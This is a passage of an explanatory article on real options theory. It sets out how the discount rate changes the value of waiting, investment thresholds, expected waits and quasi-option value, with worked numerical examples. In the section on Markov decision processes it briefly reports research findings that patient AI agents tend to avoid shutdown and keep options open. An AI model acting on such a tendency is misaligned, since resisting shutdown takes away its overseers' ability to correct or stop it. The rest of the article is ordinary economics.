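# Real options theory and how the discount rate changes the value of flexibility

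## Irreversible choices, the option to wait and the discount rate

Real options theory is the branch of economics and finance that puts a value on the freedom to delay an irreversible decision or never make it. A firm that builds a steel plant makes an irreversible choice because the plant has little use except making steel. So does a government that digs a canal through a wetland. Until they act, both hold a real option, which is the right but not the obligation to take a real-world action later. Acting uses up the option, and the theory includes the option's lost value in the cost of acting.

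Environmental economists and finance scholars developed the idea separately. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and also Claude Henry, studied the development of wild land whose future worth is uncertain. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, summarize the earlier finding that a planner who ignores the chance of learning more will understate the case for preserving the land. In finance, Myers (1976), in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, asked why firms borrow less than the tax system encourages them to. He noticed that much of a company's market value comes from investments it has not yet made and need not make. He likened these to call options, which give their holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a set price. The published version, *Determinants of corporate borrowing* (1977), uses the phrase "real options"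 in its abstract, and the name remained in use. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in the working paper *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, published as a journal article in 1986, worked out when an investor should stop waiting if a project's value changes randomly. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) then brought the method to a wide audience.

All of this work compares payoffs that arrive at different times, so it depends on a discount rate. The common view that flexibility matters more to people who care more about the distant future is harder to assess than it seems.

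### Present value, discount rate and discount factor

A bank deposit of 100 at 5% annual interest grows to 105 in a year. A promise of 105 next year is therefore worth 100 today, which is called its present value. In general, a payoff of X after t periods has a present value of X/(1+ρ)^t, where ρ is the discount rate, the rate per period at which later payoffs lose value. Economists usually write r instead of ρ when the discount rate is a market interest rate.

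Computer scientists express the discount rate ρ as a discount factor, γ = 1/(1+ρ), which is the weight on a payoff one step later. A rate of 5% a year gives a γ of about 0.952. Since ρ = 1/γ − 1, a γ of 0.99 means a rate of about 1% per step. Being patient means having a low discount rate, and so a γ near 1.

At a discount rate of ρ, an income of 1 a year forever, starting next year, is worth 1/ρ today. The textbook chapter *Chapter 11 Investment* gives the example of $1 million a year, which is worth $20 million today at 5%.

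| Discount rate per period | Discount factor γ | Weight on a payoff ten periods away | Present value of 1 per period forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.990 | 0.905 | 100 |
| 5% | 0.952 | 0.614 | 20 |
| 10% | 0.909 | 0.386 | 10 |
| 20% | 0.833 | 0.162 | 5 |

A discount factor γ means little unless the length of its time step is given. If a step is a month, a γ of 0.99 is a rate of nearly 13% a year, which is high for a business. If a step is a day, the same γ reduces the weight of a payoff one year away to less than 3% of its undiscounted weight.

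### The factory example

Dixit and Pindyck's best-known example is a factory that makes one widget a year forever, at no running cost. The factory costs 1,600 to build, and the builder can never recover that money. A widget sells for 200 today. Next year the price will rise to 300 or fall to 100, with equal probability, and stay there forever. The discount rate is 10%.

Business schools usually teach that a firm should invest whenever the present value of the income exceeds the cost. The expected price is 200 in every year, so the factory brings in 200 immediately and then a stream worth 200/0.1 = 2,000. Subtracting the cost of 1,600 leaves 600, so by this rule the firm should build.

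Suppose the firm instead waits a year to see the price. If the price is 300, it builds, because the factory is then worth 300 + 3,000 = 3,300, a gain of 1,700. If the price is 100, the factory would be worth only 1,100, so the firm does not build. A one-in-two chance of gaining 1,700 next year has a present value of 850/1.1, or about 773. The waiting premium is the value of the best plan that allows delay, minus the value of the better of acting now and never acting. Here it is 773 − 600, or about 173.

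The premium comes from avoiding the bad case. Raising the good price from 300 to 400 adds 500 to the value of each plan, so the premium stays at 173. Lowering the bad price from 100 to 50 reduces the value of building today to 350 but leaves the value of waiting at 773, so the premium rises to 423.

*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) also values the plan of a firm that waits a year but learns nothing, and so builds next year whatever happens. The plan is worth 545, which is 55 less than building now, because the firm gives up 200 of income today and saves only about 145 by paying the 1,600 a year later. The information is worth 227, the present value of a 50% chance of avoiding a loss of 500. Subtracting the 55 lost through delay leaves the premium of 173, allowing for rounding. Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and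 the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, propose the same split in general terms, with one part for new information and another for postponement itself. Environmental economists call the information part quasi-option value.

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, had earlier used the same example at half the size. The factory costs 800, building now is worth 300 and waiting is worth 386, so the premium is 86. He stresses that the premium exists only if the investment is irreversible and the firm has a real chance to invest later. If the builder of the full-size factory could get the whole 1,600 back next year, building today would be worth 827, more than waiting. If the firm had to invest now or never, perhaps because a rival was about to enter the market or a mineral lease was about to run out, it should build today and accept the risk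 of the low price.

The advantage of waiting does not depend on risk aversion. In Pindyck's version, the firm can sell off its price risk in a futures market, but building now is still worth 300, less than waiting is worth.

Acting promptly can preserve flexibility when delay risks irreversible harm. Fisher and Hanemann consider a lake that pollution may be damaging beyond repair. If an authority controls the pollution now, it can always relax the rules later if the lake turns out to have been safe. But if it waits and the fish disappear, later controls may not bring them back.

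### How much, how high and how long

Discussions of waiting often confuse three quantities: the waiting premium, which is an amount of money; the threshold multiple, which is the project value at which investing becomes optimal divided by the cost of investing; and the time an investor actually waits. A threshold multiple of 1 means that the usual present-value rule is right.

The factory has all three. Pindyck calculates that his half-size factory, worth 1,100, would be worth building at once only if it cost less than 642, so the threshold for investing is a value of about 1.7 times the cost. The factory as described is worth less than 1.4 times its cost, so the firm waits. It waits one year if the price rises and forever if the price falls. The wait can also be endless in McDonald and Siegel's model, where a project's value grows at some average rate with random swings around it. When the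 growth rate is less than half the variance of those swings, the value may never reach the threshold, so an average waiting time does not exist.

A change in the discount rate can push the three quantities in different directions. The clearest illustration has no uncertainty in it at all, a case for which Reside (2022), in *Real Options*, gives the formulas. Take a project that costs 1,000 whenever the investor chooses to pay. If it were running today it would earn 40 a year, and those earnings grow by 2% a year forever, whether or not anyone has built it yet. A short delay saves the interest on 1,000 and loses the earnings in the meantime. The best moment to invest therefore comes when yearly earnings have grown to the discount rate times 1,000. With continuous compounding the results are these:

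| Discount rate | Value of the project today | Waiting premium | Threshold multiple | Years until investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2,000 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 5% | 1,333 | 48 | 1.67 | 11 |
| 6% | 1,000 | 148 | 1.50 | 20 |
| 8% | 667 | 21 | 1.33 | 35 |

Each increase in the discount rate lowers the multiple but lengthens the wait. Going from 4% to 8% lowers the hurdle from 2,000 to 1,333, but it cuts the project's value more, from 2,000 to 667, so the value has to grow further before the investor commits. The premium rises and then falls because at 4% the investor is ready to invest and gains nothing by waiting, while at 8% the payoff is so far off that the right to it is worth little today.

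The table also assumes that today's earnings stay at 40 as the discount rate changes. If the project's value today stays at 1,000 instead, a higher rate shortens the wait, from about 26 years at 5% to about 14 at 8%.

Two of the founding treatments of the uncertain case also differ in what they hold fixed when the interest rate changes, and they reach opposite results. McDonald and Siegel fix the project's current value and its growth rate. In one of their examples, where the value has no trend and a variance of 0.02 a year, raising the interest rate from 2% to 5% lowers the threshold multiple from 2.00 to 1.56. The option on a project that just breaks even falls from 25% of the project's cost to about 16%. Pindyck fixes the payout rate, which is the return an investor loses each year by holding the option instead of the finished project. In his version, a higher interest rate raises both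 the option's value and the threshold. Both results are correct. McDonald and Siegel knew that financial options behave as Pindyck describes, but they thought their own comparison was more interesting for real investments. A claim that patience raises or lowers "the value of waiting" is therefore incomplete without specifying which quantity is meant and what is held fixed when the rate changes.

### The same problem for an artificial agent

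Researchers in artificial intelligence have their own standard model of choice over time, the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step an agent is in some state. It picks one of the actions available there, collects a reward, and moves to a new state, possibly by chance. The odds depend only on the present state and the action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The agent's aim is a policy that makes the expected sum of rewards as large as possible, with a weight of 1 on the reward now, γ on the next one, γ² on the one after that, and so on. The value of a state then obeys a simple relation:

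value of a state = the largest, over the available actions, of (reward now + γ × expected value of the next state)

The factory problem fits this form. The firm starts in a state with no factory and a price of 200, and it can build or wait. Building today gives a reward of 200 − 1,600 = −1,400 and leads to one of two states, in which the firm owns a factory that earns 300 or 100 at every later step. Waiting gives a reward of 0 and leads to a state in which the price has changed and the firm can still build. With γ = 1/1.1, the best policy is to wait one step, then build if the price is 300 and do nothing if it is 100. The starting state is worth 773, as before. Since the firm only decides when to stop waiting, this is also an optimal stopping problem.

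In an MDP, a choice is irreversible if no sequence of later actions can return the agent to the state it left. For example, no action turns a finished factory back into the 1,600 it cost. Many models of AI agents treat shutdown the same way, as a state the agent can enter but never leave. AI safety researchers have proved theorems showing that patient agents in such models, those with γ near 1, tend to avoid shutdown and keep many other states within reach. These results seem very similar to the economic claim about patience and flexibility.

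Whether a lower discount rate makes keeping options open more valuable depends partly on whose rate it is, because other things may change along with the rate. A programmer who lowers an agent's discount rate by raising γ leaves the rewards and possible moves unchanged. When a market interest rate falls, the value of the project usually changes too, and its growth rate or cost may also change.

A lower discount rate raises the value of the right to build a factory next year, but it also raises the value of the factory, because both pay off later. A more patient firm therefore does not necessarily gain more from waiting. If the factory costs 1,600 and earns 100 a year forever in the bad case, then at a low enough discount rate it is worth building even in that case, and the firm has no loss to avoid by waiting.

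## Formulas for the best moment to invest

In the factory example, all the uncertainty disappears after one year. In practice, prices keep moving, so an investor who waits a year still doesn't know what will happen the year after. McDonald and Siegel solved the problem for a project whose value keeps fluctuating. Their solution is a short formula for the investment threshold, in which the discount rate can be varied while chosen other inputs are held fixed.

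### How the project's value moves

Let V be what the finished project would be worth today, and I the cost of building it. The cost is fixed, and the investor never gets it back. The right to build never expires. Over a short time dt, the value changes by

dV = αV dt + σV dz

Here α is the average growth rate and σ is the volatility, which sets the size of the random swings. The term dz is a random draw from a bell curve with mean zero and variance dt. Economists call this process geometric Brownian motion. Each percentage change is independent of the ones before it, so a run of good years doesn't help predict the next year. McDonald and Siegel put the volatility of the stock market at 0.2, which means a year's return typically differs from its average by about 20 percentage points.

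The discount rate ρ must be higher than α. The gap between them is the payout rate, δ = ρ − α, which Pindyck compares to the dividend on a share. If δ were zero, the investor would lose nothing by waiting and would never build, however valuable the project became. As δ becomes very large, the option loses almost all its value and the ordinary present-value rule becomes correct.

### From the cost of waiting to a threshold

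While the investor waits, the option pays no income. The only return from holding it is the change in its own value, so that value must grow on average at the rate ρ. Write F(V) for the value of the option when the project is worth V. Then

ρF = αV F′(V) + ½σ²V² F″(V)

The left side is the return the investor requires per year. The first term on the right is the gain from the project's average growth, where F′ is the extra option value from one more unit of project value. The second term comes from the random swings in V. The option's value curves upward as V rises, because the investor can refuse a bad project but keeps the whole gain on a good one. A rise in V therefore adds more to the option's value than an equal fall takes away, so the swings raise its average value. F″ measures the curvature. The second term is found using Itô's lemma, the chain rule for random processes, and Reside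 works through the step line by line.

Powers of V solve equations of this kind. If F = A·V^β, with A and β constant, then every term contains A·V^β. Dividing it out leaves

½σ²β(β−1) + αβ − ρ = 0

The left side equals −ρ when β is 0 and α − ρ when β is 1. Both values are negative, but the left side is positive when β is far enough from zero in either direction. The equation therefore has one negative solution and one above 1.

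The conditions at the two ends of the waiting region settle which solution applies and where the investor should stop:

Changes in the project's value V are proportional to V, so a project that becomes worthless stays worthless. The right to build it is then worthless too, so F(0) = 0. This condition rules out the solution with a negative power of V, which would grow without limit as V approached zero, and leaves only the solution with β above 1.

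At the threshold V*, the investor pays I and receives a project worth V*, so the option to invest is worth F(V*) = V* − I. Rearranging gives V* = I + F(V*). The project must therefore be worth its direct cost plus the value of the option, which the investor gives up by investing.

The smooth pasting condition, F′(V*) = 1, requires the curve of option values F(V) to meet the line V − I without a kink at the investment threshold V*. If there were a kink, the investor could gain by moving the threshold slightly.

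Substituting A·V^β into the last two conditions gives A·V*^β = V* − I and βA·V*^(β−1) = 1. Dividing one by the other removes A, and the result is

V* = β/(β−1) × I

with

β = ½ − α/σ² + √[(α/σ² − ½)² + 2ρ/σ²]

The threshold multiple is β/(β−1), which is above 1 when σ is positive. The threshold is very high when β is close to 1 and falls toward the investment cost as β grows.

McDonald and Siegel derived the same formula in a way that makes β easier to interpret. Suppose the investor picks a barrier C and builds when V first reaches it. The date is random, but the average present value of one unit of money paid on that date is (V/C)^β, where V is today's value. If β is 2 and the barrier is twice today's value, a payoff at the barrier is worth a quarter of its face value today. The plan is therefore worth (C − I)(V/C)^β. A higher barrier brings a larger gain, but the gain comes later and is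 less certain. If a project costs 1 and is worth 1 today, and β is 2, the plan is worth 0.22 with a barrier of 1.5, 0.25 with a barrier of 2, and 0.22 with a barrier of 3. The best barrier is 2, which matches the formula.

If there is no volatility and α is positive, β becomes ρ/α and the threshold becomes ρI/(ρ − α). A discount rate of 4% and growth of 2% then give a multiple of 2.00, the same as for the certain project in the previous section. Volatility is another reason to wait, and the only one when α is zero.

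The derivation requires a constant discount rate. Many people are more impatient about a delay today than about an equal delay in ten years, which economists call decreasing impatience. *Irreversible investment under weighted discounting* (2024) applies this pattern to a firm that can keep adding capacity. Decreasing impatience makes the firm invest earlier, and the smooth-pasting condition can fail.

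### McDonald and Siegel's multiples

The formula matters in practice because ordinary inputs produce large multiples. McDonald and Siegel calculated the multiple for a range of interest rates, growth rates and variances (σ²). When the project's value has no trend and the variance equals the interest rate, β is 2 and the project must be worth twice its cost to justify investment. At an interest rate of 2% and a variance of 0.04, the variance of the stock market, the multiple is 2.62. It rises to 4.27 at a variance of 0.10 and to 9.39 at 0.30.

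Some delay is justified even when a project's value, V, is falling. McDonald and Siegel use a falling V to represent a firm with a temporary advantage, whose competitors are gradually catching up. If V falls by 5% a year on average, the interest rate is 2% and the variance is 0.04, the firm should wait until V is 36% above the cost of investing.

In all of these examples, a higher interest rate either lowers the multiple or leaves it almost unchanged. Raising the rate from 2% to 5% lowers one multiple from 2.62 to 1.86 and another from 9.39 to 4.79. But for the project that loses 5% a year, the multiple only drops from 1.36 to 1.32, because the expected decline is already a strong reason to hurry and the extra discounting adds little.

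McDonald and Siegel also allow for the project's value suddenly collapsing to zero, as it might if a rival brought out a better product. If the chance of a collapse is λ per year, the same formulas hold with ρ + λ in place of ρ. At a 2% discount rate and a variance of 0.04, a 2% annual chance of collapse reduces the multiple from 2.62 to 2.00, just as doubling the discount rate would.

McDonald and Siegel contrast this with a result by Robert Merton, one of the founders of option pricing, who showed that a chance of ruin makes a call option on a share more valuable. The results differ because shareholders who face possible ruin require the share price to rise faster for as long as the company survives, whereas McDonald and Siegel leave the project's growth unchanged.

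### Changing the discount rate

The same choice arises when only the discount rate changes. The table uses a volatility of 20%. The columns marked "no growth" keep α at zero. The last two columns keep the payout rate at 4%, so growth rises and falls with the discount rate. The cash-flow threshold is the yearly income, as a percentage of the project's cost, at which the investor should build a project that lasts forever.

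| Discount rate | β, no growth | Threshold multiple, no growth | Cash-flow threshold, no growth | Growth rate if payout is 4% | Threshold multiple, payout 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.618 | 2.62 | 5.2% | −2% | 1.71 |
| 4% | 2.000 | 2.00 | 8.0% | 0% | 2.00 |
| 8% | 2.562 | 1.64 | 13.1% | 4% | 2.78 |
| 12% | 3.000 | 1.50 | 18.0% | 8% | 3.69 |
| 24% | 4.000 | 1.33 | 32.0% | 20% | 6.59 |

With growth fixed at zero, a lower discount rate raises the multiple. The payout rate equals the discount rate here, so an investor who holds the option gives up a return of 24% of the project's value each year when the discount rate is 24%, but only 2% when it is 2%. Because waiting gives up less at a lower rate, the investor can hold out for a better project. McDonald and Siegel explain their result this way. Chetty (2007), in *Interest Rates, Irreversibility, and Backward-Bending Investment*, relies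 on the same loss from delay in a model where waiting brings information.

With the payout rate fixed at 4%, a lower discount rate reduces the multiple. Pindyck explains this by comparing how delay affects the cost and the project. A cost of I paid after T years has a present value of I·e^(−ρT). A project that is worth V today and grows at α has an expected present value of V·e^(−δT) if it is received at that date. When ρ falls and δ does not, the present value of the postponed cost rises but that of the postponed project stays the same, so delay becomes less attractive.

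The apartment building that Pindyck uses to explain the payout rate also illustrates this assumption. Suppose yearly rent is 4% of the building's value. If owners require a total return of 4%, the building does not need to appreciate. If they require 8% and rent is still 4% of the building's value, it must appreciate by 4% a year. Someone who holds only the right to buy the building at a fixed price collects no rent but benefits from all of the appreciation. A higher interest rate therefore comes with faster appreciation, which benefits people who wait.

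Both signs follow from the equation for β. Raising ρ by itself lowers the left side, so β must rise to bring it back to zero, and a higher β means a lower multiple. If α rises by as much as ρ, the left side increases, because β is greater than 1 and multiplies α. β must then fall, which raises the multiple. The multiple stays the same if the growth rate rises by 1/β times the increase in the discount rate. In the 4% row, where β is 2, growth must rise by half as much as the discount rate, so a discount rate of 5% with growth of 0.5% still gives a multiple of 2.00.

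Neither assumption is right in general. A fixed payout rate suits assets that trade in financial markets, where prices adjust until holders earn the going return. Pindyck shows that in such a market the investor's own patience does not matter. If the investor can trade an asset whose price moves in step with V, they can hold the option and sell short the right amount of that asset to cancel every random gain and loss. The combination carries no risk, so it must earn the riskless interest rate r, and in the equation for β, r replaces ρ and r − δ replaces α. Two owners with very different levels of patience would build at the same threshold, because either could borrow or lend, or sell the option at its market price. The argument fails if no traded asset follows the project's value, as with a new product unlike any existing one. For those cases, Pindyck suggests choosing a discount rate and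 solving the original equation, but he warns that without further assumptions no theory determines the correct rate.

### Thresholds in cash flow

Investors do not observe V directly. They see a price, a rent or a yearly profit, and they calculate V from it using a discount rate. A project that yields P a year forever, with P growing at α, is worth P/(ρ − α). Multiplying the threshold V* by ρ − α gives the cash flow at which the investor should build:

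P* = (½σ²β² + αβ) × I

With no growth, the cash-flow threshold is ½σ²β² times the cost, which gives the fourth column of the table. For any fixed growth rate below the discount rate, a higher discount rate raises both β and the threshold.

A patient investor requires a higher value relative to cost but invests at a lower cash flow. When the discount rate falls from 4% to 2%, the required multiple rises by about 31%, but the value of each unit of permanent income doubles, so the required income falls from 8% of cost to 5.2%. When the payout rate is fixed at 4%, V is always 25 times the cash flow, so the required value and the required cash flow both fall as the discount rate falls.

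Businesses often express caution as a hurdle rate, a minimum yearly return on cost that is higher than their cost of funds. With no growth, the ordinary present-value rule is to build as soon as P reaches ρ times the cost. At a 24% discount rate, the formula requires a return of 32%, which is eight percentage points more. At 2%, it requires 5.2%, which is 3.2 points more but over two and a half times the discount rate. A lower discount rate therefore reduces the gap between the required return and the discount rate in percentage points but increases the ratio between them.

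In Pindyck's more detailed model, the thresholds for project value and cash flow also move in opposite directions. The project costs 100 to build and makes one unit of output a year at a running cost of 10. The firm can stop production whenever the price is below 10 and restart it later for free. The interest rate is 4% and the price has a volatility of 20%. Pindyck keeps the interest rate fixed and lowers the price's growth, which raises the payout rate from 4% to 8%. The price at which the firm should build rises from 23.8 to 29.2, while by his formulas the value of the project at that price falls from about 380 to about 190. Slower price growth reduces both the project's value and the reward for waiting, but the loss of value has the stronger effect on the price threshold.

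Of the comparisons in the table, the one that holds the cash flow and its growth fixed is most like raising γ in a Markov decision process, which also leaves the rewards unchanged.

### The waiting premium

The premium depends on both the multiple and how far the project is from its threshold. For a project that costs 1,000 and is worth 1,000 today, building now gains nothing, so the premium equals the whole value of the option. With no growth and a volatility of 20%, the premium falls from 341 at a discount rate of 2% to 250 at 4% and 105 at 24%. With the same volatility but the payout rate fixed at 4%, it rises from 194 at a discount rate of 2% to 250 at 4% and 361 at 8%.

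If the cash flow is instead fixed at 40 a year with no growth, a discount rate of 4% makes the project worth 1,000 and the premium is again 250. At 2% the project is worth 2,000. Building now would gain 1,000, and the best plan, waiting until the project is worth 2,618, is worth only 47 more. Below about 1.2%, the investor builds at once and the premium is zero. At 8% the project is worth 500, half its cost, and the right to build it later is worth 31. The premium is therefore largest for a project near break-even, and lowering the discount rate can move a project toward that point or away from it.

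### How long the project lasts

The cash-flow results so far assume that the project earns money forever. Gryglewicz, Huisman and Kort (2008), in *Finite project life and uncertainty effects on investment*, replace this with a project that runs for T years from the day the firm builds it. On that day the project is worth P(1 − e^(−(ρ−α)T))/(ρ−α). This is still a fixed multiple of P, so V follows the same random process as before and β does not change. The cash-flow threshold becomes

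P* = β/(β−1) × I × (ρ−α)/(1 − e^(−(ρ−α)T))

A higher discount rate now both lowers the multiple β/(β−1) and raises the last factor, the yearly income needed to make the project worth one unit of money. The last factor barely changes for a machine that lasts one year, because almost all the income arrives before discounting has much effect. For a dam that lasts a century, it rises almost in proportion to the discount rate. The next table gives P* as a percentage of cost, with no growth and a volatility of 20%.

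| Discount rate | 1-year project | 5-year project | 20-year project | 50-year project | Everlasting project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 375 | 76.5 | 20.6 | 9.5 | 3.7 |
| 2% | 264 | 55.0 | 15.9 | 8.3 | 5.2 |
| 4% | 204 | 44.1 | 14.5 | 9.3 | 8.0 |
| 12% | 159 | 39.9 | 19.8 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| 24% | 150 | 45.8 | 32.3 | 32.0 | 32.0 |

In the one-year column, a lower discount rate always raises the cash-flow threshold, so by either measure a more patient investor is more reluctant to build. A lower rate always reduces the threshold in the everlasting column. For project lives in between, the threshold falls and then rises as the rate comes down. The turning point is near 10% for a five-year project, near 4% for a 20-year project and near 2% for a 50-year project. Lowering the rate would therefore encourage investment in a 20-year power station if the rate started at 12%, but discourage it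 if the rate started at 3%.

This pattern is most extreme as the discount rate approaches zero. With no growth, β approaches 1, and both the threshold multiple and the value of an everlasting income grow without bound. These effects offset each other, so the cash-flow threshold approaches ½σ² times the cost, or 2% of cost when volatility is 20%. If a project has a fixed lifetime T, its income is worth only T times P at a zero discount rate. This finite value cannot offset the growing multiple, so the cash-flow threshold rises without limit, however long the lifetime.

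An unbounded threshold also means that the investor may never build. When V has no trend, the chance that it ever reaches a barrier C is V/C. Starting from break-even, an investor with a discount rate of 24% has a 75% chance of building someday. The chance falls to 50% at a rate of 4% and 38% at 2%, and it approaches zero as the rate does. An investor who barely discounts accepts these odds because the payoff is so large in the rare cases where V reaches the threshold. This result depends on V not declining on average. If V loses 5% a year and volatility is 20%, the multiple never exceeds 1.4, even for an investor who does not discount at all.

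The formula also assumes that the firm can build only once, but firms usually replace a worn-out bridge or power station. *An Optimal Multiple Stopping Approach to Infrastructure Investment Decisions* (2015) models a firm that makes a series of such investments, with a discount rate of 10% and growth of 5% in its main example. The prospect of later projects lowers the threshold for the present one. This effect is small when growth is slow, so that ρ − α is large, because later projects then have little present value. It is also small when equipment lasts a long time, because the replacement is far off.

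Gryglewicz and his co-authors focus mainly on risk, and their results show how the discount rate can change without anyone becoming more or less patient. Investors in financial markets usually require a higher return on riskier projects, so more volatility increases the discount rate as well as the size of the swings. Holding revenue growth fixed, the researchers separate three effects of volatility on the cash-flow threshold. Larger swings make the option more valuable, which raises the threshold. The higher discount rate makes the project less valuable, which also raises it. But the higher rate also increases the payout rate, so waiting costs more, which lowers the threshold.

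For projects that last forever, the investment threshold always rises with volatility. For projects with a limited life, it falls at first if the discount rate includes a market premium for their risk. In one example, with revenue growing at 8% a year and a riskless rate of 10%, the threshold for a 30-year project falls until volatility reaches about 12%. This decline reverses the best-known prediction of real options theory, that more uncertainty makes firms more hesitant to invest. If the discount rate is constant instead, more volatility raises the threshold whatever the project's lifetime.

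### The expected time to investment

The threshold and the wait can move in opposite directions, as they did for the certain project. When the project's value is uncertain, McDonald and Siegel give the average time until V reaches V*:

average wait = ln(V*/V) / (α − ½σ²)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula applies only when α is greater than ½σ², since no average exists otherwise.

Gutiérrez (2021), in *Real options and the perverse effect of interest rates on investment timing*, examines how interest rates affect this expected wait in the standard model. A higher rate can lengthen or shorten the wait, depending on whether the model starts from the project's value or from another fluctuating quantity, such as cash flow, and on which parameters the modeller takes as given.

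One example is a project that costs 1,000, with growth of 3% and a volatility of 20%. If the project is worth 1,000 today at either discount rate, raising the rate from 4% to 8% cuts the average wait from 185 years to 84, because the threshold drops and growth is unchanged. If instead the project yields 50 a year today at either rate, the same increase lengthens the average wait from 24 years to 84. That income is worth 5,000 at 4%, close to the threshold of about 6,400, but only 1,000 at 8%, where the threshold is about 2,300. A few extremely long waits pull all these averages up. When the average is 24 years, more than half of the waits are shorter than three years.

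Gutiérrez finds that when the payout rate is the given parameter, the results are the same whether the model starts from cash flow or from the project's value, because cash flow is a constant share of that value. But a higher interest rate can still hasten or delay investment, since it raises both the threshold and the speed at which V approaches it. Gutiérrez shows that a higher rate favours investment when the project starts far from its threshold, because the faster growth then outweighs the rise in the threshold. With a payout rate of 4%, a volatility of 20% and a project worth exactly its cost, raising the interest rate from 8% to 12% shortens the average wait from 51 years to 22. If the project is already worth 2.7 times its cost, the same change lengthens the wait from about one and a half years to about five, because the rise in the threshold matters more over a short distance.

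Volatility also affects whether a higher interest rate encourages or discourages investment. Gutiérrez concludes that a higher rate tends to encourage investment in high-technology sectors and discourage it in mature ones. The formula for the average wait suggests that this is because high volatility pushes the threshold further away and reduces α − ½σ², the net speed of approach, so an extra percentage point of growth shortens the wait more. According to Gutiérrez, the implications for timing remain even when the firm can reverse the investment at no cost.

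## Models in which waiting brings information

In McDonald and Siegel's model the uncertainty never ends, but in many real decisions it does, for example when a drug trial finishes or a year of sales shows whether customers want a product. In models of such decisions, the investor waits to learn something definite. The discount rate affects both the value of that information and the cost of waiting for it.

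### Wild land and quasi-option value

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied a planner who, as in Henry's problem, can never undo development and learns only later what the wild land is worth. They concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict the development of wild land to some extent.

Mäler and Fisher, in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, give a version with two periods and an all-or-nothing choice. Let G be the gain in the first period from developing the land instead of leaving it wild. In the second period the land is worth W if it is still wild and D if someone has developed it. The planner learns W and D at the start of that period. With a discount factor of γ on the second period, the two plans are worth

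develop now: G + γE[D]

leave it wild and decide later: γE[max(W, D)]

where E means the average over the possible outcomes. A planner who expected to learn nothing would have to settle on one use in advance, so leaving the land wild at first would be worth only γ times the larger of E[W] and E[D]. Quasi-option value is the difference that learning makes:

quasi-option value = γ × (E[max(W, D)] − max(E[W], E[D]))

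The value of information cannot be negative, because a planner who sees each outcome before choosing can always do at least as well, on average, as one who picks a single use for every outcome.

In a simple example, a valley will be worth 100 in the second period if it is developed, and either 300 or 0, with equal probability, if it is still wild. Developing it now brings an extra 80 in the first period. If the planner waits and learns what the wild valley is worth before deciding whether to develop it, the expected second-period value is 200. Without that information it is 150, so the quasi-option value is 50γ, where γ is the discount factor. At a discount rate of 10%, waiting is worth 182 and developing now is worth 171. A planner who ignored the coming information would value the wild valley at 136 and develop it now.

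Subtracting one plan from the other gives the rule for the first period, which is that development should go ahead now only if G is greater than γE[max(W − D, 0)]. In the valley, 80 must be greater than 100γ, which requires a discount rate above 25%. If G, W and D stay fixed, a lower discount rate only raises γ. The quasi-option value rises in proportion to γ, and the waiting premium rises from 11 at a rate of 10% to 19 at 1%. The common claim that patience makes flexibility more valuable is therefore true in this model, because the gain from developing now comes in the first period and any regret comes later.

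Quasi-option value measures what information is worth to a planner who has already decided to leave the land wild, so it differs from the waiting premium. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, distinguishes it from the value of information to a planner who is still free to develop at once. The second value is never larger than the quasi-option value. In the valley at 10%, the quasi-option value is 45, but a planner who is still free to develop would pay only 11 for the information.

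A small quasi-option value can still change a decision. Mäler and Fisher describe a study by Albers, Fisher and Hanemann of Khao Yai National Park in Thailand. The study divided the land into four plots and the future into three periods of 12 years. The planner could preserve each plot, allow light use, or irreversibly convert it to farms and eucalyptus plantations. Preservation would be worth more if the park kept a viable population of elephants, and less if tourism collapsed. A planner who expected to learn would preserve two plots. A planner who used only average values would develop one of those two, halving the local parkland, even though the option value was only 1.6% of the land's total value.

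### When the prospect of learning favours commitment

Developing a valley is all or nothing in this model, but most choices are matters of degree. In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein showed that when a planner can choose how much to commit, the prospect of learning more is not always a reason to commit less.

His theorem concerns a planner who chooses an amount x today, receives some information, and then chooses again. Better information makes the planner's later beliefs more extreme, moving them further toward one answer or the other. Its effect on today's choice depends on how the future value of an extra unit of x varies with those beliefs. The prospect of better information favours a larger x today if that value is on average higher when beliefs are extreme than when they are moderate, and a smaller x if it is on average lower. Mathematically, the slope of the future value with respect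 to x is convex in the probabilities in the first case and concave in the second.

*Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) examines in detail one of Epstein's examples, in which a firm must buy its machines before it knows the price of its product. After it learns the price, it can hire workers but cannot buy or sell machines. If workers can easily replace machines, the prospect of learning the price leads the firm to buy fewer machines and fill any gap with workers. If workers are productive only when they have machines to use, the firm buys more machines, even though it cannot sell them later, because a large stock lets it expand when the price is high.

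Narain and colleagues argue that such exceptions are rarer than they seem. They define learning as favouring flexibility if better information moves the first choice closer to the point that leaves the most freedom later, wherever that point lies, and argue that Epstein's firm is therefore no exception. They also show that conditions which later economists had called necessary for the effect are only sufficient. They change one benefit curve in a numerical example meant to prove necessity, and the effect returns although the condition still fails. But they accept that there are real exceptions. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2005) finds that the effect fails when people have a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution, meaning that they are very reluctant to accept less in one period in exchange for more in another.

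The possibility of repair also matters. Mäler and Fisher consider a resource that people can restore at a fixed cost per unit. If the planner would otherwise use only a little of it at first, the prospect of more information increases that use, because such a small amount probably won't need to be restored, but it reduces use if the planner would otherwise use a lot. They suggest that this may be why scholars have disagreed about whether uncertainty over climate change justifies larger or smaller cuts in emissions today.

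In Epstein's theorem, the discount factor multiplies the entire second-period value. Changing it makes the effect of information larger or smaller, but cannot turn a convex curve into a concave one. So if the prospect of learning favours more machines for an impatient firm, it does so for a patient one too, provided the later payoffs stay the same.

### Irreversible damage and irreversible spending

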